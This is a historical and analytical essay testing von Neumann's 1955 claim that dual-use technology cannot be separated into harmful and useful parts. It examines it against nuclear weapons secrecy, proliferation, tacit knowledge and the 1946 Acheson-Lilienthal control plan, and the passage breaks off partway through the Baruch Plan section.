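# Can dual-use technology be separated into harmful and useful parts? Von Neumann's 1955 claim and the record of weapons diffusion

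## What von Neumann claimed in 1955 and how it can be tested

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military ends or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. A nuclear reactor can supply a city with electricity or make plutonium for bombs. A small drone can survey a field or carry a grenade. Since the Second World War, governments, and more recently companies, have tried to spread the useful applications of such technologies while limiting access to the harmful ones. They have classified research, licensed exports, inspected factories, sold weaker versions to the public and signed treaties that ban using a substance for certain purposes rather than banning the substance itself.

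In June 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, that no one could keep useful and harmful technology separate for long because the techniques lie too close together. He estimated that military secrecy would last perhaps five years, and that a division of any technical field into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within a decade. Both estimates can be checked against the seventy years of history since then.

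### Von Neumann and the *Fortune* essay

Von Neumann came from Budapest, joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the early 1930s and spent much of his later life working on weapons. According to the American Institute of Physics's career record, *John Von Neumann*, he advised the US Army from 1940, the Navy from 1941 and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1943, and chaired the Defense Department's committee on guided missiles from 1954. He was also a pioneer of computing. In 1945 he set out the concept of the stored-program computer, a machine that holds its instructions in memory alongside its data, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*.

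On 23 October 1954 the White House announced von Neumann's appointment to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, as Physics Today's *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) reported. According to EBSCO's *John von Neumann*, he accepted despite his concern over the Oppenheimer affair, in which the commission had stripped the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance. He served from March 1955 until his death in February 1957.

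So von Neumann knew official secrecy first-hand, at a time when it was growing. American law allowed the government to issue secrecy orders forbidding inventors to disclose patentable inventions. According to the U.S. Congress, the number of these orders rose from 3,435 in the summer of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958.

Von Neumann's own computers had both the harmful and the useful applications he wrote about. *Fortune*'s editors, in their note to the 1955 printing of *Can we survive technology?*, credited his computer MANIAC with a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and with new understanding of the weather. IEEE Computer Society's *John Louis Von Neumann* notes that national laboratories built copies of the computer he developed at Princeton, while he continued working with Los Alamos on calculations for the bomb.

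*Fortune* had commissioned the essay for a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", whose other contributors included the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren. In *Americans to Celebrate*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg (2025) describes the series as mostly cheerful and von Neumann's essay as the exception.

Von Neumann's 1955 essay covered more than weapons. He argued that for two centuries industrial societies had absorbed the strain of new technology by spreading over more territory. Faster machines had enlarged the area that tasks affected more than they had shortened the tasks, and by 1955 that area was approaching the size of the earth. He considered nuclear energy, automation and deliberate control of the climate, and found that each was useful and could also serve destruction. Any constructive scheme for controlling the climate, for instance, would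 rest on techniques that could also be used for climate warfare. He thought technology itself was neutral, but that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could also destabilise.

Not all of von Neumann's forecasts came true. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be intervening in the climate by then on a scale hard to imagine. He did better on carbon dioxide from coal and oil, which he suspected had already warmed the world. He also warned that most first guesses about the social effects of technology turn out wrong, so his figures for secrecy and separation should be checked against the record.

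### The argument of "Science the indivisible"

The claims about separation come in a short part of the essay with the heading "Science the indivisible". Von Neumann wanted to rule out one "pseudosolution" at the start, namely that governments could end the crisis by suppressing whichever technologies looked most obnoxious. In order, his reasons were these:

1. The parts of technology, and the sciences beneath them, are so intertwined that in the long run only an end to all technological progress would stop any one part.
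2. On a more immediate level, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".
3. Everyone who has tried to keep classified military science apart from open science knows this. Success is transient, "lasting perhaps half a decade", and nobody intends more.
4. If governments sorted the topics of any technical field into useful ones and harmful ones, the division would probably "diffuse into nothing" within ten years.
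5. That separation, however, would have to endure to be of any use. Military secrecy is different, because there even a few years' gain may be important.
6. Since the harmful techniques sit near the useful ones and have military value, whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage over those who keep it.
7. A ban would therefore need enforcement throughout the world. Any authority able to enforce it would have to be so powerful that its existence would mean states had already resolved their conflicts.
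8. Prohibition runs against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and people would accept it only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

He called the last of these the most important, and cited as evidence how quickly the regions worst hit by the war had returned to industrial life. The point about a world authority had a recent precedent. In 1946 the United States had proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but failed to win Soviet agreement.

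Much of this is an argument against prohibition, which means stopping people from developing a technology. Separation is a different policy, which lets the useful part spread and holds back the rest. Because the sciences are intertwined, nobody can forbid all nuclear weapons research and leave nuclear physics as it was. That is a strong argument against prohibition but a weaker one against separation, because a government can leave the science alone and control a later step between the science and a weapon.

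Harmful and useful techniques can be closely related and still be separable. They can share nearly all their science but differ in one step, and if that step needs a scarce material or a conspicuous factory, it can be used to separate them. Von Neumann's conclusion that separation is impossible holds only if no field has such a step. He asserted this with the word "everywhere", but he gave no argument for it and examined no cases.

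Von Neumann thought the most satisfactory course would be to eliminate war as a means of national policy. But the revulsion that followed the First World War had not lasted twenty years, and he doubted that practical fear alone would restrain anyone. He saw no alternative but to rely on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year, and eventually on new political forms and procedures, which he did not describe. He believed that progress had no cure and that only relative safety was possible.

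This alternative fits poorly with his demand that a separation must last. If safety comes from a series of temporary measures, one of them could well be a separation that holds for eight years and is then replaced by another. Permanence is a reasonable requirement when a danger is just as bad if it arrives late, but less so when a delay gives people time to build defences or negotiate. Much of the case against separation therefore depends on the value of a few years, which von Neumann recognised for military purposes but not for any others.

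### What would count against him

Von Neumann's claim that separation is "never possible" means that no line between useful and harmful techniques holds. His forecast that a separation would dissolve in a decade is weaker, because it allows the separation to exist for a time. He may have meant only that no separation is permanent, in which case the two claims are nearly the same. But if his wording is taken literally, a line that held for a while would contradict the first claim and not necessarily the second.

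| What happens to a line | Strong claim: separation is never possible | Weak claim: separation is temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Those it was meant to exclude get the harmful use almost at once | Stands | Too generous to the line |
| It holds for some years and then dissolves | Fails as worded | Stands, and its figure of a decade can be compared with the actual interval |
| It holds for several decades | Fails | Fails for that technology |

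One good counterexample is enough to refute "never". The weak claim contains the word "probably", so a single long-lived line would be some evidence against it, but only a pattern of them would overturn it. On a third reading, every line fails in the long run, with no date attached. No evidence could refute that claim, because a line that has held for sixty years could still fail later. The essay is testable because it gives figures of five and ten years.

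A counterexample also has to be of the right kind. The useful side must be in wide use; if a government suppressed the civilian applications along with the weapon, it inhibited the technology and separated nothing. And somebody must have wanted the harmful side and had some prospect of getting it. A fence that no one has tried to climb tells us little about fences. (Why one line outlasts another, once these conditions are met, is a further question.)

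Secrecy must also be distinguished from separation. Secrecy keeps information from outsiders, whatever its use, while separation divides harmful uses from useful ones. Either can succeed without the other. A government may publish the physics of a weapon but still control the material needed to build it, which maintains separation without secrecy. Or it may keep an invention entirely to itself, including the civilian applications, which achieves secrecy without separation. Von Neumann moved from secrecy to separation with the word "similarly". The analogy is partly sound, since independent discovery and espionage threaten both. But a fact is far easier to copy than a reactor or a tonne of uranium, so even if secrets usually lasted five years, that would not show that separations last ten.

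### Is half a decade the right figure for secrecy?

Von Neumann cited no cases to support his estimate of half a decade. Fifteen years later, a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on scientific matters, took up the same question of how long classified information can remain unknown to potential enemies. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the group, and its members included Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb. They guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. They were more pessimistic in their covering memorandum, calling it unlikely that classified information in general would stay secure for as long as five years.

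The task force's agreement with von Neumann is only limited evidence for his claim. The task force described its own answer as a guess and did not count how many secrets had been kept or lost. Its views also may not have been independent of his, since AIP lists two of its members, Seitz and Teller, among the people connected with him.

On one point, the task force drew a finer distinction than von Neumann had. Its members thought that secrets generally leak fast, but that some kinds of knowledge are easier to keep secret than others. They thought classification does little good in basic research and the most good close to design and production, where the secrets are detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques.

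Other insiders rejected the general claim. *Security Classification of Information*, a manual in the Federation of American Scientists' online library, records the disagreement. The military writer Hanson Baldwin held in 1946 that no military secret can be kept for long. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, replied in a 1948 speech that this view "flies in the face of the facts". His example was the pulse detection of submarines, which the United States had spent years working on and had kept secret while it mattered. John Foster, a former head of research at the Pentagon, refused in 1974 to put a number on how long a secret stays useful, because that depends on the state of the technology, both sides' spies and political events.

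Bush's example shows that a secret can do everything its holders want and still be short-lived. It does not refute von Neumann, who accepted that secrecy is worthwhile even if it gains only a few years.

### What dual use means, and where a line can run

The term "dual use" has a narrow and a broad sense. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. In arms control and export control (which requires a government permit to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad), it commonly means technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, it means technology with a good, or at least not bad, main purpose and a potentially harmful use that its developers did not intend.

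The two senses classify some cases differently. Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, a free program for flying small multi-rotor aircraft, in drones that explode on their targets. This is a military use of a civilian tool, but whether it is harmful depends on how one judges the war, and Righetti and Boulanin caution that military use need not be misuse. A burglar who scouts a house with a hobby drone is using it harmfully, but not for a military purpose.

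Von Neumann based a conclusion about useful and harmful techniques on evidence about open science and secret military science, without noting that these are different distinctions. Anyone testing his claim first has to ask which distinction a given policy was supposed to enforce.

Governments disagree on whether advanced AI counts as a dual-use technology, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes. In *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, Bächle and Bareis go further than von Neumann, who called technology neutral. They argue that the boundary between civilian and military technology has gone and that AI is violent by design, because the systems that translate or run logistics can also identify targets. This establishes that civilian and military uses share the same underlying technology, which was also von Neumann's starting point, but leaves open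 whether harmful and useful parts could be separated in what is built on it.

A dividing line has to be drawn around something, and there are five main candidates.

- Knowledge: some people may not learn certain facts or methods. American law treats nuclear weapon design data as "Restricted Data", secret from the moment it comes into being and with no date of expiry.
- Materials and activities: the science is open, but holding a substance or doing a certain kind of work requires permission, as with the rules on which biological experiments a laboratory may carry out and where.
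- Performance: everyone may have the technology, but the public gets a weaker version, such as robotics software released with its riskiest functions taken out.
- Purpose: the same object is allowed for one end and forbidden for another. Boston Dynamics, a maker of walking robots, sells general-purpose machines and prohibits customers from arming them.
- Users: approved people get the thing and others do not, as when researchers share risky code only with trusted colleagues who accept terms of use.

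In practice governments and firms combine them. A government may put a machine under export control because of its performance, then grant or refuse a licence depending on the buyer.

These lines fail in different ways. A line around knowledge can fail quickly and completely when one person publishes, because nobody can make readers forget. A line around materials tends to fail one shipment at a time, and inspectors may catch the next one. A line around purpose restricts how people use something they already have, so protection depends entirely on what they choose to do and what happens to them if they are caught. Von Neumann appealed to the laborious separation of classified from open science, which was experience with knowledge and bears much less directly on the other four lines.

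### Starting and stopping the clock

How long a secret lasted depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. The FAS manual calls the period during which an adversary lacks classified information about a weapon system "lead time". Any of four events can end it: the adversary discovers the information independently, someone reveals it by accident, someone leaks it or obtains it by spying, or the owner declassifies it. These events can occur decades apart.

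In a hypothetical case, a country tests a new weapon in year 0 and its main rival tests one in year 4. A physicist publishes the working principle in year 25, and a tenth country builds the weapon in year 50. From these dates, someone could accurately report an interval of four years to support von Neumann's claim or fifty years to dispute it.

When to stop measuring a technology's spread depends on the danger. If the worry is a hostile power, the measurement should end when the first rival has the technology. This is closest to what von Neumann had in mind when he wrote about military classification. The resulting measure, the secrecy interval, is the time from a technology's first working version to its first possession by someone its holder meant to exclude, and it best suits his half-decade estimate. If the worry is that a small group or an individual might use the technique, publication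 matters more, provided that the published account is enough to work from. If the danger grows with the number of holders, the measurement should end when possession is widespread. Von Neumann also considered this danger, since he expected matters to get harder once countries beyond the two superpowers could use their full offensive power.

The date of declassification is a poor endpoint for any of these purposes. When the FAS manual was written, the United States had kept some Restricted Data classified for more than forty years, and other countries could have worked out the contents in that time.

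The Defense Science Board gave five years as the average time a secret holds and one year as the safe assumption. The two figures are consistent because a planner who needs a secret to hold cares about the secrets that leak early, which an average does not show.

Measuring how long secrecy or a separation lasted also requires choosing a starting point. For secrecy, the interval starts with the first working version, while for a separation it starts when the line comes into force, which may be years after the invention. The separation ends when someone it was meant to exclude obtains the harmful use, by breaking the rule or finding a way around it. If a line has not failed, only the minimum time it has lasted is known. A line drawn in 1970 that still holds in 2026 has lasted at least fifty-six years, more than five times the decade von Neumann allowed.

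## The secret of the atomic bomb

According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines* (1996), von Neumann drew up the basic design of one component of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The United States first tested a bomb of this type on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded a close copy in 1949.

The Soviet test took place years before von Neumann's essay appeared in June 1955, so the four-year interval cannot count as a successful prediction. He may even have arrived at "half a decade" by rounding up that interval. The case is still worth examining because we now know what the Soviet Union was doing in those four years, and France and China tested their first bombs after he wrote.

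### The intervals

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei and can be many times more powerful. The years of the first tests below come from MacKenzie. The intervals are differences between those years, so any interval could be off by some months.

| State | First fission test | Years after the US | First thermonuclear test | Years after the US | Years from fission to thermonuclear |
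|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 | 3 |

The secrecy interval was four years for the fission bomb and one year for the hydrogen bomb, and both ended with a Soviet test. Under a stricter definition of "thermonuclear", a later Soviet test would count as the first hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann's figure is about right for the fission bomb and too long for the hydrogen bomb.

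However, these dates record when a country exploded a bomb, which can be years after it learned how to make one. In June 1945, about a month before the first test, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, says Soviet intelligence had known of Western bomb research since September 1941. The Soviet Union therefore spent the four years between the American and Soviet tests building a bomb whose plans it already had. If the secrecy interval ends when the rival gets the information, it was negative for this bomb.

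The secret of the hydrogen bomb was kept from the American public for more than a quarter of a century, compared with about a year for the Soviet government. The physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable principle for the bomb in 1951, and the American government has never officially disclosed exactly how it works. In 1979 a magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish a writer's conjectures about it. The Department of Energy went to court to stop the article but ultimately failed, and by fighting the case it effectively confirmed some of the conjectures. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a 1956 technical report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

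### What shortened the Soviet interval

Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet fission bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. They had already started their own design but decided it would be safer to copy one that worked. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme) had needed for the original. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had an obvious interest in crediting his scientists rather than the spies, but the time they took supports his account.

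Some of what the Soviet team learned came from the American government. In 1945 it published Henry Smyth's reasonably detailed history of the project, known as the Smyth Report, partly to inform public debate and partly to head off lurid speculation. This alarmed the more cautious British government. The report explained the military significance of fission, disclosed that there were two bomb materials, plutonium and uranium-235, and described in general terms how the project had produced them. This was useful to a rival because the Americans had paid for several approaches at once, not knowing which would succeed. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi conclude that the report and Fuchs's data gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel, concentrating on plutonium first and leaving uranium separation for later.

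The Smyth Report also left out a good deal. Dennis points out in *The Less Apparent Component*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that the report contained much about the uranium bomb but little about the plutonium bomb. He counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets. This fits the Defense Science Board's later view that classification is most useful close to design and production.

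Perhaps the most valuable fact was that the bomb worked, and the United States could not use the weapon without revealing it. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima, Stalin also saw a threat from the West, and he turned a modest research effort into a top national priority. Similarly, many people in France had thought that only a superpower could build the bomb, until Britain's test of October 1952 undermined that belief. The French government committed itself to a weapon in 1954. After China's test, developing countries had reason to think they could build one without being highly industrialised.

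It is harder to estimate how many years espionage saved, and the dates of other programmes give only a rough comparison. France took about five years, from 1955 to 1960, apparently with its own design, despite political opposition and with less urgency than Stalin imposed. This suggests that the stolen design did not save the Soviet Union a decade. But France started later, when more information was public and its scientists had more experience with nuclear materials, so the comparison may understate what Fuchs contributed.

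Von Neumann's estimate does not depend much on how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union. If he saved it two years, the American monopoly would have lasted six years without him, rather than four. If the Soviet programme had taken much longer than that, the British test would have ended the monopoly at seven years. An American law of 1946 had cut Britain off from American nuclear research too, but Britain is an awkward case because its scientists had helped to build the original bomb, and Fuchs was one of those who later helped to reconstruct it from memory. On any of these assumptions, the monopoly would have lasted between four and seven years.

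### The Nth Country Experiment

By the spring of 1964 four countries had the bomb and China was about to become the fifth. American officials wanted to know how many more could follow. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set up a secret project, the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone.

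Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that Livermore chose three young physicists with doctorates because they were ignorant of nuclear weapons. They began in the university library, where they found plenty of material that the American "Atoms for Peace" programme had released to promote civilian nuclear energy. When they wanted to run a test, they sent a written description through an intermediary to anonymous bomb designers, who worked out the result and sent it back.

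Nautilus reports that the work took three years part-time and ended in 1967. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, listed a December 1966 report by the three participants, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, so the design itself may have taken closer to two and a half years. The laboratory's summary report followed in March 1967. After a tour of secret briefings, a Livermore designer told the participants that their bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

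Keeping the design secret is an unreliable safeguard, because twenty years of classification had not stopped three novices from working it out. They also had an advantage over the wartime scientists that censorship could not remove, which was, in Dobson's words, that "we knew it could work".

But the experiment is weaker evidence about who could actually get a bomb. Nobody built the device, so the three participants never had to produce plutonium or recruit machinists. Some of the most experienced weapon designers in the world also gave them answers that a real Nth country would have had to get by carrying out and interpreting its own experiments. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium and uranium rather than scientific know-how. That is right for know-how found in a library, but making a weapon takes other kinds too.

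### Tacit knowledge and "uninvention"

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the skill of making nuclear weapons exists largely in people rather than in documents. Explicit knowledge can be put into words, equations or diagrams, and anyone can copy it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, since most riders could not explain how they do it. Widely published explicit knowledge is practically impossible to lose, but tacit knowledge can disappear when the people who have it retire or die without training successors.

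MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough (they suggest two generations), the weapons would, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". The diagrams would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would partly have to invent it again. This contradicts the common opinion that disarmament is futile because nobody can forget how to make the bomb.

One of the three kinds of evidence was the wartime history of Los Alamos, where physicists badly underestimated how much work would remain once they understood the physics. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once the material was available. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan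 was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be routine.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they insisted that the programs were only approximations and that experienced people had to judge when to trust them. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and given up. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty to seventy fully experienced designers,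 depending on the estimate.

The history of later programmes is the most relevant evidence for von Neumann's claim, because it shows how much a copied secret helps the country that obtains it.

Britain should have had the easiest task, because more than twenty members of its team had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they compiled a working manual from memory. The British hoped to copy the American bomb without repeating all the work, and in 1944 they planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 it had a non-industrial staff of more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The bomb took five years, longer than the original, and its design differed significantly from the one they had meant to copy. Shortage of money and obstruction by other government departments account for some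 of the delay, but the team also repeatedly had practical difficulty making things its members could describe perfectly well.

China had less help. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb in 1957 but never delivered it. The Chinese remembered the visiting Soviet weapon designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak", though two of them left behind some shredded documents in 1960 that the Chinese could still read. China's programme took about nine years and involved several hundred thousand people. Pakistan reportedly received the detailed design of a tested bomb from the Chinese government and still needed several years to master it.

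From the mid-1970s Iraq spent heavily on a nuclear weapons programme, searching the open literature thoroughly and buying advanced equipment from companies in Germany, the United States and elsewhere. When inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found that it had neither enough material for a bomb nor a settled design. An Israeli air raid had seriously set the programme back in 1981 by disabling the reactor that may have been meant to supply plutonium, but Iraq also lacked skilled people.

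Iran's difficulties with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, are a smaller example of the same thing. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that many of the machines destroyed themselves before engineers traced the fault to technicians who had assembled them with bare hands, leaving sweat on the parts that unbalanced them. Apparently nobody had told the Iranians to wear gloves, although they had plenty of information about how to build a centrifuge.

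### How strong is the argument?

The best evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi comes from their own chapter. If local, personal skill were indispensable, newcomers should often have failed at first. Yet as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, the first test of every foreign programme had succeeded. The notable failures were in the United States, at Livermore, which opened in 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. Dennis treats this as a striking demonstration of missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately departed from what Los Alamos had done, so the failures are better evidence of the risks of a novel design than of the difficulty of copying an old one.

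The length of the national programmes is also ambiguous evidence of how long a bomb takes to design. All of them had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium as well, and nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and draw no conclusion about how many years a design takes. The designers they interviewed also had a stake in the argument. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that testing is needed to maintain judgement supported their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

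Tacit knowledge seems to matter most for the first bomb. If each new weapon needed its own hard-won skills, every country should have been slow to move from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs. But the Soviet Union, Britain and China all did so faster than the United States had, and China needed only three years.

Skill can also become less important with time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but now anyone with a little training can run it on a machine they have bought. Powerful computers now do calculations that Los Alamos did by hand. Iraq's failure shows that buying equipment did not remove the need for skill in 1991, but it does not show how much skill the equipment of 2026 requires.

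MacKenzie and Spinardi concede two further objections to the idea of uninvention. Any future programme would know that the bomb is possible, and civilian nuclear power would keep many of the relevant skills alive even if every weapons laboratory closed. They also concede that a crude weapon might need much less skill than the sophisticated ones their interviewees had worked on. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could make a crude weapon with readily available equipment. Teller dismissed the idea, Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, and no one is known to have tried what he described.

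Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a determined state, but will make its programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The writer Jonathan Schell has argued that the world cannot erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, allows that this may be so but thinks weapon design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. Both can be right, since Schell is talking about whether the knowledge exists and Ford about how quickly anyone could use it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling the whole system of materials, competences and institutions around the weapon, and that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of this.

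### Why there are only nine

As of March 2026, Nautilus counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built weapons but dismantled them in the early 1990s. Four states had the bomb in the spring of 1964, so the total rose by five over the next six decades, while more and more information became public. If secrecy had been the main barrier, the number should have risen much faster.

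The most obvious alternative explanation is that fissile material is hard to get. In the Manhattan Project, producing it took far more work than designing the bomb. As many as 45,000 people at a time helped build the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used more electricity in 1945 than Canada generated during the entire Second World War. Spies can steal a bomb design but not a plant of that size, and every later programme has had to make its own material, with Israel a partial exception. This difficulty explains well why the bomb takes years to build and why small groups have not built one. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, also depend on it.

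Neither access to the secret nor cost explains which states have the bomb. China, Pakistan and North Korea were poor when they built one, while many richer countries with nuclear industries never have. Carrigan describes how Waldo Stumpf, who later headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, was sent to Karlsruhe to work on West Germany's fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, and took what he learned home. South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, but West Germany did not.

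That difference looks like a matter of choice, though governments choose under pressure. Alliances probably account for part of the restraint, since a state under American protection has less reason to want its own bomb. But Britain and France were American allies and built their own anyway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by which most states have renounced the bomb, makes it harder for a government to change its mind, but North Korea shows that it cannot stop a determined one. The treaty's separate effect is also hard to measure, because some governments that joined had already decided against the bomb for other reasons.

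I would not rank these explanations too confidently, because they depend on each other. Scarce material makes a programme long, expensive and easier to detect, which gives allies time to offer protection, opponents time to apply pressure, and the government time to reconsider. Restraint would be much harder to maintain if anyone could buy the material. But if many more governments were determined to have a bomb, scarcity would slow them down, as it did China, without stopping most of them.

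Von Neumann's half decade is therefore a fair estimate of how long the American monopoly lasted, but too long an estimate for the bomb's secrets. The case does not support his inference that because secrecy fails, separating harmful from useful technology will fail too. The Soviet Union had the design before the United States had tested it, and three novices could work one out by the late 1960s. Yet eighty-one years after the first test only nine states have the weapon, so something other than ignorance of how the bomb works has limited their number.

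## Separating nuclear power from nuclear weapons

Nine years before von Neumann's essay, the American government commissioned an attempt to separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons, which he thought impossible. In January 1946 it set up a committee on the control of atomic energy, headed by Dean Acheson of the State Department. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led its technical advisers. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Robert Oppenheimer was the main author of the resulting plan and believed that control had to rest on something other than secrecy. The plan therefore focused on materials and the plants that process them, and once it was in full operation, there would be no more secrets about atomic energy.

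### The line of 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) called an activity safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators intended and even with very little supervision. It called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after subtle alterations. The problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning that into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a country with a mine would still need factories and a weapons laboratory to make a bomb.

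| Activity | Class in 1946 |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Safe |
| Small reactors with denatured fuel, for research and for making radioactive materials | Safe |
| Large power reactors with denatured fuel and no other uranium or thorium | Safe, with some supervision |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous |
| Enriching uranium-235 | Dangerous |
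| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous |

Denaturing means mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element, whose atoms behave the same chemically but have a different weight. The mixture still works as reactor fuel but is unsuitable for a bomb, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes. The advisers estimated that a government that seized the fuel of one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. It would have to shut down the reactor, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and build weapons plants. They considered such reactors safe largely because these steps were difficult and conspicuous.

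Only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe reactors. Making it would also generate about as much electricity as the safe reactors produced, so both the dangerous and the safe activities were part of the power industry. The advisers wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own and run the dangerous plants, and to license the safe reactors to governments and companies. They considered leaving the dangerous plants under national control and sending inspectors, but concluded that the prospects for security would then be "hopeless".

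The advisers warned that the line "will not stay fixed" and that an authority unable to keep re-examining it would deserve no confidence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* aimed only at arrangements likely to remain valid "for the next decade or two". Oppenheimer and his colleagues concluded that somebody competent should be employed to redraw the line. Von Neumann later gave such divisions roughly the same lifetime, but rejected them because of it.

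Because the technical facts were secret, the public misunderstood how much denaturing could do. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, assembled twelve of its scientists to explain. In a Department of State press release of 9 April 1946, they said that a control system based solely on denaturing could not give adequate safety. Removing the denaturant would require a smaller plant of the same general type as the one at Oak Ridge. Building it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plant already existed, the work would take months. The scientists thought it unwise to count on even one year without reasonable assurance that nobody had such a plant.

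Most power reactors today run on uranium that is in effect denatured, though it is now called low-enriched. The common isotope uranium-238 dilutes the uranium-235 to a few per cent. Denaturing worked less well for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made with plutonium it described as reactor-grade, which contains more of the isotopes that weapon designers prefer to avoid. Ordinary power reactors also turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, so they do not fully meet the 1946 conditions for a safe reactor.

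### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added sanctions against violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the control system was in place. On 19 June the Soviet Union proposed destroying the bombs before establishing controls, which would have shifted the greater initial risk from itself to the United States.

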